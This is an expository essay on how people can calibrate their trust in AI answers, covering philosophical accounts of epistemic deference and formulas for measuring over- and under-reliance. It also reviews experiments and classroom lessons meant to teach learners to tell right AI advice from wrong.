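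Depending on the stakes, a person may be right to act against an answer that is probably correct. Suppose an identification app says that a mushroom is edible and a forager thinks it is poisonous, and the app is again 95% accurate and the forager 70%. The forager is probably wrong, but an 11% chance of poison is a good reason not to eat it. Someone in this position should act against the AI if wrongly accepting its answer would do more than about eight times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it (285 divided by 35). If one answer was much more likely than the other to begin with, the calculation has to include those odds, which also affect what an alarm from a check means.

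### Estimating the two numbers

Nobody consulting a chatbot knows *a* and *p* exactly, but *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) proposes a rule that doesn't require them. Lange argues that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities on what to believe, and that users should defer to them by default. Users should hold back if the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence the system probably didn't take into account. The first two conditions are signs that *a* is lower than it looks, and the third is a reason to doubt the system on that particular question. The fourth can raise *p*, as when a doctor has seen a patient limp and the system has only the scan.

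Lange rejects preemption for AI because its usual dangers are worse there. A system with an excellent record and hidden workings can seem infallible, and users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. There is some evidence that this kind of deference is harmful. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

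The last of Lange's conditions is also the easiest to abuse, since almost anyone who dislikes an answer can think of a consideration the system might have missed. Lange suggests giving the system the new evidence and asking again. This is sensible, but a changed answer is informative only if the system wouldn't also have changed it for a bad reason. Lange also thinks that few current systems have earned default deference. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on that accuracy and a way for users to notice problems. Narrow medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical testing come close. A general chatbot is much further from this standard, because no one has validated it for everything people ask.

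Goldman lists several kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge a source that knows more than they do, including how well experts argue. A novice who can't assess the technical premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that quickness and polish can mislead, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. This warning applies even more to chatbots, which reply fluently to good and bad objections alike.

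Novices can also consult other experts or look at credentials. The nearest equivalents for AI are published test results, which are more helpful the more closely the test resembles the intended use. Novices can also ask who benefits. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A buyer might keep those figures in mind when reading an AI company's report on its own model.

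Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, but it isn't obvious how novices can mark an expert's answers to questions they can't answer themselves. His solution is that many questions become easy later. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. The editor can do something similar by recording the chatbot's answers and marking them when the broadcasters' archives reply. A few dozen marked answers on one kind of question give a rough estimate of *a* for that kind. The estimate goes out of date when the company changes the product.

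### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Few people can judge even one of these papers, and nobody could read them all in a week, so almost everyone with an opinion about the results is deferring to something other than their own judgment.

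The three withdrawals out of 722, about 0.4%, reflect only the mistakes that led to a withdrawal within a day. The error rate can't be read from this figure, because errors in long proofs can take much longer to find. The manuscripts also don't show how often the model succeeds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Anyone deciding whether to trust its next attempt needs to know what happened with the rest.

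About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can verify each step. If a proof passes this check, the reader no longer has to trust the model that wrote it, even if that model has a terrible record.

The reader still has to trust the checker, but this is a much smaller demand, because the same program checks every proof and many people have reason to look for faults in it. The reader also has to trust that the formal statement is the intended one. A checker will reject a proof with a sign error in one of its steps, but it will accept a correct proof of a statement that has the wrong sign. It will also accept a theorem about objects that don't exist because of a mistake in a definition. Someone who knows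 the field therefore has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper, which usually takes far less work than following the proof.

So the two groups of papers call for different kinds of trust. For the other 55%, a mathematician weighs the model's record, the reactions of specialists and whatever parts of the argument they can follow. A graduate student who finds a suspicious step in one of these papers may well be right, particularly if it falls within their speciality. If the same student doubts a result that Lean has accepted, they should check the statement. An outsider can't assess the steps or the statement, but can find out whether a paper has a checked proof and whether an independent specialist has read the statement, and can defer on that basis.

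### Trust that stops asking

Mathematicians who use a proof checker don't question its reliability each time they run it. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), argues that relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind is a distinct form of trust. Climbers trust their ropes this way. Nguyen's household keeps a shared shopping list online, and whichever spouse is at the shop buys what is on it without asking who added an item or why. Nguyen's notion of trust is narrower than Lee and See's, which also covers a person who relies on a machine and worries the whole time.

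Nguyen thinks that people with limited time and attention couldn't manage without unquestioning trust. Skipping checks saves effort but unavoidably makes people vulnerable. On this account, gullibility is being too quick to let outside things into one's thinking unchecked.

Trust of this kind can still be calibrated, even though a person who has stopped asking isn't adjusting it at the time. Nguyen describes the attitude as a general disposition, which people can reach by deliberating and can later question. A climber can inspect the rope before setting off and then forget about it on the rock face. Similarly, an editor can test a chatbot on one type of question, accept its answers of that type for a month, and then test it again, or sooner if the company announces a new version. Between tests, the editor's behaviour looks exactly like blind deference, but a bad result at the next test would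 end it. How often to test depends on how fast the system changes and how much harm an undetected failure would do.

Nguyen also points out that people take in goals as well as information this way. Someone who trusts a fitness tracker without question may adopt its daily scores as their reason for exercising. Even if the tracker counts steps perfectly, they may end up pursuing a goal they never chose.

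### Questions of value and purpose

The formula needs a value for *a*, the share of the AI's answers that are correct. Suppose the editor asks a chatbot whether the reference book should include series cancelled after one episode. The chatbot might be better than the editor at estimating how many readers will look them up. But the publisher should decide whether the book is for those readers or for historians of television, and the chatbot's good record on broadcasting dates gives it no authority over that decision.

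Several philosophers who defend or study deference on facts draw a similar line. Hardwig limits his argument to propositions for which there is evidence, and in a note he describes moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals. Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, says that experts are easiest to identify when we have an independent check on who gets things right, and that we have no such check for moral expertise. Baril says that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs seems an important part of living well, so some people may reasonably prefer to do it even when an authority is available. Coeckelbergh (2025) doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs they didn't form voluntarily, and those beliefs shape how they treat others.

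There are serious arguments for deferring on moral questions too. Zagzebski extends authority to moral and religious matters. Lackey rejects preemption, but one of her examples supports deference here. Someone who knows that they are bad at recognising sexism and that a colleague is good at it will probably do worse if they weigh the colleague's word against their own unreliable impressions than if they just accept it. Paulina Sliwa makes a similar case for moral advice in general. People who fear that their judgement is biased can't rely on further reflection to correct it, because reflection gives them more chances to talk themselves into what they wanted. If some moral answers are correct, an AI system could in principle be better than most people at finding them, and it would have no promotion or marriage at stake.

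These arguments show that moral deference can be reasonable, but not that anyone could yet have good grounds for deferring to an AI on a contested moral question. The person in Lackey's example has somehow learned that the colleague is reliable, perhaps by repeatedly finding that the colleague had been right. To show that an AI is reliable, someone would have to write an answer key, and on contested questions the key would contain its author's values. A score of 95% would mean that the system agrees with that author 95% of the time. The case against deferring to an AI is therefore stronger on contested moral questions than on those where nearly everyone accepts the same answer.

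The limit on deferring to an AI is firmest on questions about a person's own purposes. An AI might become better than patients at predicting which treatment they will later regret, and a patient could sensibly defer to it on that question of fact. But the patient might still choose the treatment because a small chance of seeing a grandchild born is worth a likely regret to them. Even an accurate prediction would not make that choice a mistake.

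People can still use a chatbot to think about values. Lackey's model of the expert as adviser suits this task well. A hospital ethics consultant can help a family by explaining the options clearly and listening to their worries, even when nobody can say which option is right. A chatbot can likewise lay out considerations, and the user can judge how helpful they are without knowing how often the chatbot is "correct".

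Deferring to an AI only on facts is difficult in practice because its answers usually mix facts with value judgements. A patient who asks whether an operation is worth it may get a confident answer that combines survival rates with a view about how much pain an extra year of life justifies. If the system has a good record on survival rates, the patient has good reason to defer on those. To use them, the patient has to notice that the answer also contains a value judgement and ask for the two separately.

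## How to measure whether a learner's trust is calibrated

To tell a learner who judges AI advice well from one who accepts all of it, a tester needs many questions and advice that is sometimes wrong. The questions must be factual so that the tester can write an answer key.

### The procedure

The learner first answers a question alone and says how confident they are. The tester, who knows whether the AI's advice is right, then shows it to the learner. The learner gives a final answer and a new confidence rating. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them recorded a first answer in this way.

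In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues followed the procedure with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They then saw advice from a simulated AI, marked as high, medium or low in confidence, and could change their answer and rating. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI expressed confidence in its right answers and doubt about its wrong ones, but by only 2 points when its confidence was misleading. A tester who wants to measure calibration should ask for percentages, because a rating of 3 out of 4 doesn't specify how often the answer should be right.

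The learner's first answer, given before seeing the advice, matters because a learner who agrees with right advice may have recognised it as good or may already have thought the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) criticise studies that record only the final answer for this reason in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Similarly, a learner who is wrong when the AI is wrong might have made the mistake without it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) counted participants as over-relying whenever they were wrong on an item where the AI was also wrong. Because even people who saw no advice can "over-rely" by this measure, the study used a group without AI as a baseline. The groups that saw wrong suggestions did significantly worse than the baseline group.

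However, people who have committed to a first answer tend to examine the AI's answer more carefully, so a test that asks for one may show less over-reliance than occurs in their ordinary work. Students who turn to a chatbot because they don't know where to start may also have no first answer to record. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, a study of 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT during course quizzes. Instead of a first answer, they recorded whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it had addressed the question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right.

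Learners should take the test before the course, after it, and again some weeks later, with new questions and no reminders of what the course taught. The last session should include questions without AI advice. Dumbalska, Bakker and Dubey (2026) report randomised trials with 1,222 people in which AI help made participants perform worse once they had to work without it. A course that encourages people to use AI could have the same effect.

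### Error rates and the two reliance ratios

The simplest measures are two error rates:

Over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice shown

Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice shown

The share of appropriate decisions is the number of times a learner accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice, divided by the number of items. It can differ from accuracy, because a learner may reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. Some studies report only how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. Raees and Papangelis note that neither figure shows whether the advice was correct.

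Schemmer and colleagues narrow the measurement to cases where the learner and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. They define two ratios:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the learner switched to the right answer ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the learner kept the right answer ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

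Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a learner who scored 1 on both would always side with whichever party was right. A test needs many items to measure them well. Suppose an editor is right on 70 questions in 100 and a chatbot on 80, and their errors are independent. Only 24 questions would count towards the first ratio and 14 towards the second. In a 20-item test, the second would depend on about three questions.

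In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received the AI's advice without an explanation had an RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR to 39%, a borderline statistically significant increase, and left RSR about the same. So the explanations made people more willing to accept correction without clearly making them more likely to follow wrong advice.

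The AI in this experiment was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 test reviews so that it was right on half of them. People given plain advice got 54% of their final answers right, compared with 55.5% on their own, so their reluctance to switch to the AI's answers seemed to do them little harm. If they had switched equally often when the AI was right 86% of the time, and their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have got about 65% of answers right. Accepting all of the AI's answers would have raised that to 86%.

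### Telling discernment from suspicion

A course can reduce over-reliance just by making people reject more of everything. To detect this, testers can borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. The theory supposes that each piece of advice gives the learner some impression of soundness, and that the learner accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Right advice makes a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. *H* is the share of right advice the learner accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same two rates. From them the tester calculates discernment, *d′*, and the criterion, *c*:

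*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

*z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.90) is about 1.28. *d′* is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make on the learner, and it is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. *c* measures the learner's tendency to accept advice (negative values) or reject it (positive values).

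Suppose a publisher tries two courses and tests learners on 100 items, with the AI right on 80 of them.

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.90 | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |
| After course A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 56 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 68 |
| After course B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |

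Both courses cut over-reliance by 30 points, but that figure alone doesn't show how much their results differ. Course A made learners more suspicious but hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. They reject 16 more right answers to catch 6 more wrong ones, and would have done better by accepting everything, which scores 80. Course B doubled discernment, and its learners now outscore both the AI alone and their earlier selves.

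Course A could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (16 divided by 6). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a criterion for accepting answers that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. Even so, a publisher who wanted stricter editors could probably get them by sending a memo instead of running a course. Course B is better than course A whatever the stakes, because its learners catch as many errors and reject fewer right answers.

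Something like course A happens in practice. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) highlights a study of three interventions that all reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. The opposite mistake is to treat greater acceptance as better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared interfaces that presented an AI's advice in more or less detail. Between the first and last versions, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.7% to 66.9%, mainly because people accepted more advice and the AI was right on 75% of trials. Accepting all the advice would have raised that share to 75%. Calculated from the pooled acceptance rates, *d′* rose only from about 0.31 to 0.38.

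That comparison is possible only if the tester reports what the AI scores alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds two benchmarks, the person's score alone and the best possible score from combining both sources of information. The second shows how much room a course had for improvement.

If a learner rejects every piece of wrong advice, *F* is 0 and *z*(*F*) is infinite, so *d′* can't be calculated without a correction. The usual one adds half an item to the number accepted and one to the number shown, so that 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21. With 20 pieces of wrong advice, one learner's *d′* can easily be off by a third of a point by chance, so the comparison between courses should use whole classes.

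### Scoring confidence

Accepting advice is a yes-or-no decision, but trust comes in degrees. Before deciding, learners can also state the probability that the advice is right, and the tester can score those probabilities with a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For each item, the tester takes the difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o* (1 if the advice was right, 0 if it was wrong), squares it, and averages the results:

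Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0. Grouping the items by the probability the learner gave splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − Brier resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

Brier resolution = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²

Uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of items to which the learner gave the probability *f*ₖ, *o*ₖ is the share of those on which the advice was right, and *ō* is the share right overall. Despite its name, the reliability part measures miscalibration, so a low figure is good. A higher Brier resolution means the learner is better at sorting the advice into more and less trustworthy groups. Uncertainty depends only on the items, and is 0.16 for all four learners below because the AI is right on 80 of 100.

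| Probabilities the learner states | Reliability | Brier resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every item | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 50% on every item | 0.090 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 90% on 80 items (72 right), 40% on the other 20 (8 right) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 100% on the same 80 items, 70% on the same 20 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.146 |

If a system is right 80% of the time, a learner who gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no Brier resolution, because the ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A course of warnings might bring that learner down to 50% on everything, which would make the Brier score much worse. Another learner who is overconfident throughout can still score better than the first by being less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. That learner only has to lower the numbers, while the first has to learn where the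 system fails.

### Questionnaires in place of behaviour

A simpler method is to ask learners how much they trust AI and how well they understand it. *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, April 2026) compared 432 undergraduates' answers to such questions with their behaviour. The students predicted the output of 14 short Python programs with advice from a chatbot, which was right on eight and deliberately wrong on six. They accepted 86% of the wrong advice and rejected only 2.4% of the right advice. About 62% of their decisions were appropriate, compared with the 57% they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

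Students who reported more trust in the chatbot made fewer appropriate decisions (a correlation of −0.42). Self-rated AI literacy was almost unrelated to appropriate reliance overall (0.03). Among students with little trust in the chatbot, those who rated their literacy higher did better, but this advantage disappeared as trust rose.

Pitts and colleagues suggest that the trusting students were worse at telling right advice from wrong. They may be right, but the students rated their trust after the task, and anyone who had spotted the planted errors had a reason to report less trust. Nearly everyone also accepted nearly all the right advice, so a student's score depended almost entirely on how much wrong advice they rejected. Either discernment or general suspicion would have raised that score. The average rates give a *d′* of about 0.90 and a *c* of about −1.53, which suggests that the students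 had some ability to tell right advice from wrong but rarely acted on it.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found in its first study that people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their test scores more. The 246 participants solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT on each. On average, they got 13 right and believed they had got 16.5. An earlier sample working without AI had averaged 9.5, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Participants' confidence was also a weak guide to which of their answers were right. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

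This last correlation was small. It was 0.21, and 0.20 among the 245 AI users in a second study, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. Participants again rated their own AI literacy, and people who overrate their logic may also overrate their knowledge of AI. The second study also had 207 people work without AI. They overestimated their scores by 3.9 items, compared with 3.8 for the AI users. In that comparison, AI raised people's scores but barely changed how much they overestimated them. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which had 704 participants, people with and without AI instead underestimated their scores on a final test.

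Questionnaires can also miss a real change. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson of about 15 minutes that raised self-rated AI literacy and made people less easily persuaded by AI. Self-rated trust stayed flat, and neither rating predicted how far people were persuaded. An evaluator using only the questionnaires would have missed the effect on persuasion.

### Unrealistic error rates

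Experimenters prefer an AI that makes many mistakes, because one that is right 95% of the time makes only five errors per 100 items. Fregosi and colleagues' simulated AI was right on 10 of 20 puzzles. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used an AI designed to be wrong on almost every question, and warns that the results may not hold for an AI that is usually right.

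The error rate can reverse a verdict on a course. Where *a* is the AI's accuracy, the share of appropriate decisions is

*aH* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*).

If the AI in the publisher's test had been right on only 50 items, learners would have made 60 appropriate decisions before teaching and 65 after course A, so the course in suspicion would have looked like a success. Course A improves the score whenever the AI is right less than 60% of the time. At 95% accuracy, even course B's learners would make only 88.5 appropriate decisions, compared with 95 if they accepted everything, because they still reject one right answer in ten and there are few errors to catch. They would do better to accept everything once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

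A tester can measure *H* and *F* on a test where the AI makes many errors, then put the AI's real accuracy into the formula. But people become warier when they keep meeting errors, so both rates may change when errors are rare. It is safer to keep the error rate realistic and combine results across learners. If 30 learners each answer 100 questions and the AI is wrong on 5 of them, together they will make 150 decisions about wrong advice, which is enough to judge a course but not any single learner.

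### Timing and items learners cannot judge

Learners tested straight after a lesson on AI errors will expect planted mistakes and reject more advice, which lowers *F* whether or not they have learned anything. They will also still remember the teacher's examples. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time. A better test comes weeks later and mixes the items into ordinary work, with the learners' prior agreement. The items should also match the kind of work the learners do. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to their expertise.

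Some errors are undetectable, such as a wrong station name when the editor has no archive to consult. On items like these, *d′* will be near 0 however good the course is. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish such random errors from systematic ones, which follow a pattern that people can learn. A tester can check the items first by giving them to experienced people with the same time and sources. If these people accept wrong advice as often as right advice, the tester can't use the items to measure what a course has taught.

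Scoring by outcomes is also unfair to a learner who sensibly defers to the AI on a question it happens to get wrong. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu) describes an alternative that counts reliance as appropriate when the learner had good reason to expect the AI to do better. To apply that standard, the tester has to know what evidence the learner had about the AI.

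Passi and colleagues also point out that a chatbot's answer may be partly right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* handles this by scoring each statement in a text, counting the errors a person corrects and the true statements they wrongly change. A test should also allow "I don't know" as a final answer, since that may be the best response to an undetectable error. Without this option, an editor who would have left the entry blank has to guess, and the tester records the guess as trust or distrust.

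## Teaching how AI systems work and where they fail

In most teaching about AI, the teacher explains how a chatbot produces text, shows the class some of its mistakes and asks everyone to be careful. This requires few resources, fits into an hour, and gives learners reasons instead of orders. But a warning that chatbots make mistakes applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it gives learners a reason to accept fewer answers but no way to tell which ones to reject. Such a warning may shift the criterion, which is the learner's general readiness to accept advice. It should improve discernment (*d′*), the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, only if it also identifies a difference between them.

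### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested an explanation of this kind on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 pupils to read a roughly four-minute text on how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts for it, and what it gets wrong, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only the opening, which took about a minute and described ChatGPT and its strengths.

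The pupils then worked on eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger children. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils said whether they would use the solution, and those who declined chose from a list that left out ChatGPT's answer. A pupil who rejected a right solution therefore could not get the puzzle right.

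Overall, the pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong solutions. The rate was 48.7% among those who had read the full text and 55.9% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who had read the full text rejected 36.8% of the right solutions (28 out of 76), compared with 19.1% (13 out of 68) in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its data justify. The 95% confidence interval for the text's effect on wrong solutions, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so a useful reduction is still possible. But Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the full text. This probably made the text look more effective than it would be in a classroom, where a teacher can't exclude pupils who skip the reading.

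Even so, the pupils who read the text made fewer appropriate decisions, 57% compared with 62.5%. Half the advice in the test was wrong, which made suspicion unusually useful. If ChatGPT had been right on 80% of the puzzles and the pupils had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 61% and 74%.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because pupils would then have accepted fewer wrong solutions too. But pupils did accept slightly fewer, and the study was too small to rule out a larger drop. The timings also fit a general reluctance to accept ChatGPT's solutions. Pupils who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them. Puppart and Aru link this to slower, more analytical thinking, but pupils who took longer over right solutions also rejected more of those.

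The text also gave readers little they could use to spot errors. Knowing that a chatbot predicts the next word doesn't help anyone decide which of eight puzzle solutions is wrong. The text described ChatGPT's errors as unpredictable. Its most specific hint was that ChatGPT is especially likely to invent things when a question requires a very narrow answer, which is useful for questions about Olympic medallists but not for logic puzzles.

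Yet some of the wrong solutions had visible faults. One puzzle gave the ages of four people as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's working had one of them aged 6. Of the 36 pupils, 21 accepted its answer. In another, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 pupils accepted that. Pupils taught to compare each line of the working with the question might have caught both errors, even without learning how language models work.

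Other short texts have worked better. In an experiment cited by Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a brief warning that the model performed worse on data unlike what it was trained on, so people knew when to doubt it. Puppart and Aru also cite Morrill and Noetel, whose five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. A short explanation can therefore work, at least with the simpler systems that earlier experiments used.

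### A workshop with practice

A longer lesson at a French middle school had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) evaluated a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15. It covered how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The pupils discussed faulty answers together, then worked in small groups on prompts, the instructions a user types to a chatbot. Each group received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary.

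Two days later, the pupils and a control group that had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The final sample had 116 pupils, 76 from the workshop and 40 controls. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three prompts contained the information the chatbot needed, and three left out something important. Nobody told the pupils about this difference.

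The table sets the results beside those from Estonia, with *d′* and *c* calculated from each group's overall rates.

| Group | Right advice or good prompts accepted | Wrong advice or poor prompts accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, opening only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Estonia, full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| France, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
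| France, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

The French workshop seems to have had a better result than the Estonian text. Its pupils accepted 15 percentage points fewer poor prompts and only 5 points fewer good ones. In Estonia, readers of the full text accepted wrong advice 7 points less often, but they also accepted right advice 18 points less often. The comparison is imperfect because the French rows concern prompts and the Estonian rows concern answers. A pupil who notices that a question leaves something out may still believe a false answer to a well-written question.

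The evidence that the workshop improved discernment is weak, though. Clerc and colleagues calculated *d′* for each pupil and found averages of 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). The interaction between the workshop and prompt quality, a direct test of whether the workshop affected poor prompts more than good ones, was not significant either. The fall in *d′* in Estonia could also be due to chance.

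The group that took the workshop was more discerning and, as measured by *c*, also more cautious. Clerc and colleagues report no difference in bias between the groups, but they measured it with a different statistic, β, whose logarithm is *d′* multiplied by *c*. When *d′* rises while *c* moves towards zero, β can stay almost the same. The rates in the table give a β of 0.79 without the workshop and 0.81 with it.

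The workshop had a larger effect on what pupils did after using a poor prompt. Workshop pupils asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. This comparison covers only poor prompts, so it can't show whether pupils had learned when to ask or had just become readier to ask. Pupils who asked more follow-up questions also tended to write better final answers, but only in the workshop group. Workshop pupils also distinguished more sharply between the chatbot's answers to good prompts and its answers to poor ones, which is closer to what a course in calibrated trust needs. This difference from the control group was significant.

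The workshop pupils' final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, and the controls' averaged 10.3. Some of that gap may have existed already, because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable and did not know how good the pupils were at science. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, so the workshop group included only pupils who turned up both times, while the controls had to turn up only once. If the absentees were less diligent, leaving them out made the workshop look more effective than it was.

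The study's groups also differed in both the explanation and the practice they received, so a class that had only practised might have done just as well.

### Deeper explanation

Perhaps both lessons explained too little. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that calibrated trust should be an explicit aim of teaching about machine learning, and that it depends on how deep and specific a learner's understanding is. In one of their examples, pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a tree and then write them as code. They start with a ready-made game, then change its cards or rules, and finally design their own. A pupil who has done this can trace a wrongly sorted animal to a missing card or a bad rule, and so has less reason to give up on the whole system because of an error.

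Few current lessons go this far. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of school activities that included 89 on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Of these, 69 only let pupils use a model, and 17 let them design one or change it substantially.

Haritz and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their approach calibrates trust. Much of their case rests on experiments about algorithm aversion, in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake but were more willing to use it if they could adjust its output slightly. The people in those experiments were using finished systems, not building them. Making people more willing to use an algorithm also helps only if they were rejecting it too often. The Estonian pupils accepted about half of the wrong solutions, so many of them needed to be more skeptical.

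It is also doubtful that a decision tree teaches anyone much about chatbots. A pupil can follow every branch of the tree, but card-sorting would not let them trace why ChatGPT, in one screenshot in the Estonian text, described the statesman Jaan Tõnisson as a wrestler with an Olympic medal. Building a small model may be a good way to learn that training data matter, but knowing whether the chatbot looked the answer up is probably more useful for judging a factual answer like this one.

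More experience with AI doesn't always make trust better calibrated. According to Haritz and colleagues, novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge have the best calibrated trust, and very frequent users may rely on it too much. They suspect that the frequent users know the tools well without understanding how the tools fail. That is plausible, but these users may also have come to overtrust AI after a long run of good answers, much as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* came to overtrust their navigation system.

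### The misspelt map

Many teachers prefer to show a memorably absurd error. *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press report from August, describes a training session for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor asked an AI tool to create a world map, and it labeled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". The teachers gasped and laughed, and the instructor recommended the demonstration to anyone who wanted to keep children from trusting these tools too much.

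The map shows in a few seconds that an AI product can fail at something a ten-year-old could do with an atlas. That may be a necessary start for a pupil who thinks a computer can't be wrong. But it is poor practice in telling correct answers from wrong ones, because an error like "Sopth" is obvious, while the errors that mislead people look just like correct answers.

The map also tests only one function, drawing legible labels inside a picture. A tool that fails at this may still be excellent at answering geography questions in text. A pupil who concludes from the map that AI can't locate Egypt has learned something false and may stop using a function that works. Knauer, a high school teacher who attended the training, didn't want to "scare students away from AI" or encourage them to run to it.

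A teacher who repeats the demonstration a year later may get a perfect map because the tool has improved. If errors in the earlier map were the class's main reason for caution, pupils would then have a reason to stop being cautious, even though the tool may be no better at the tasks they use it for.

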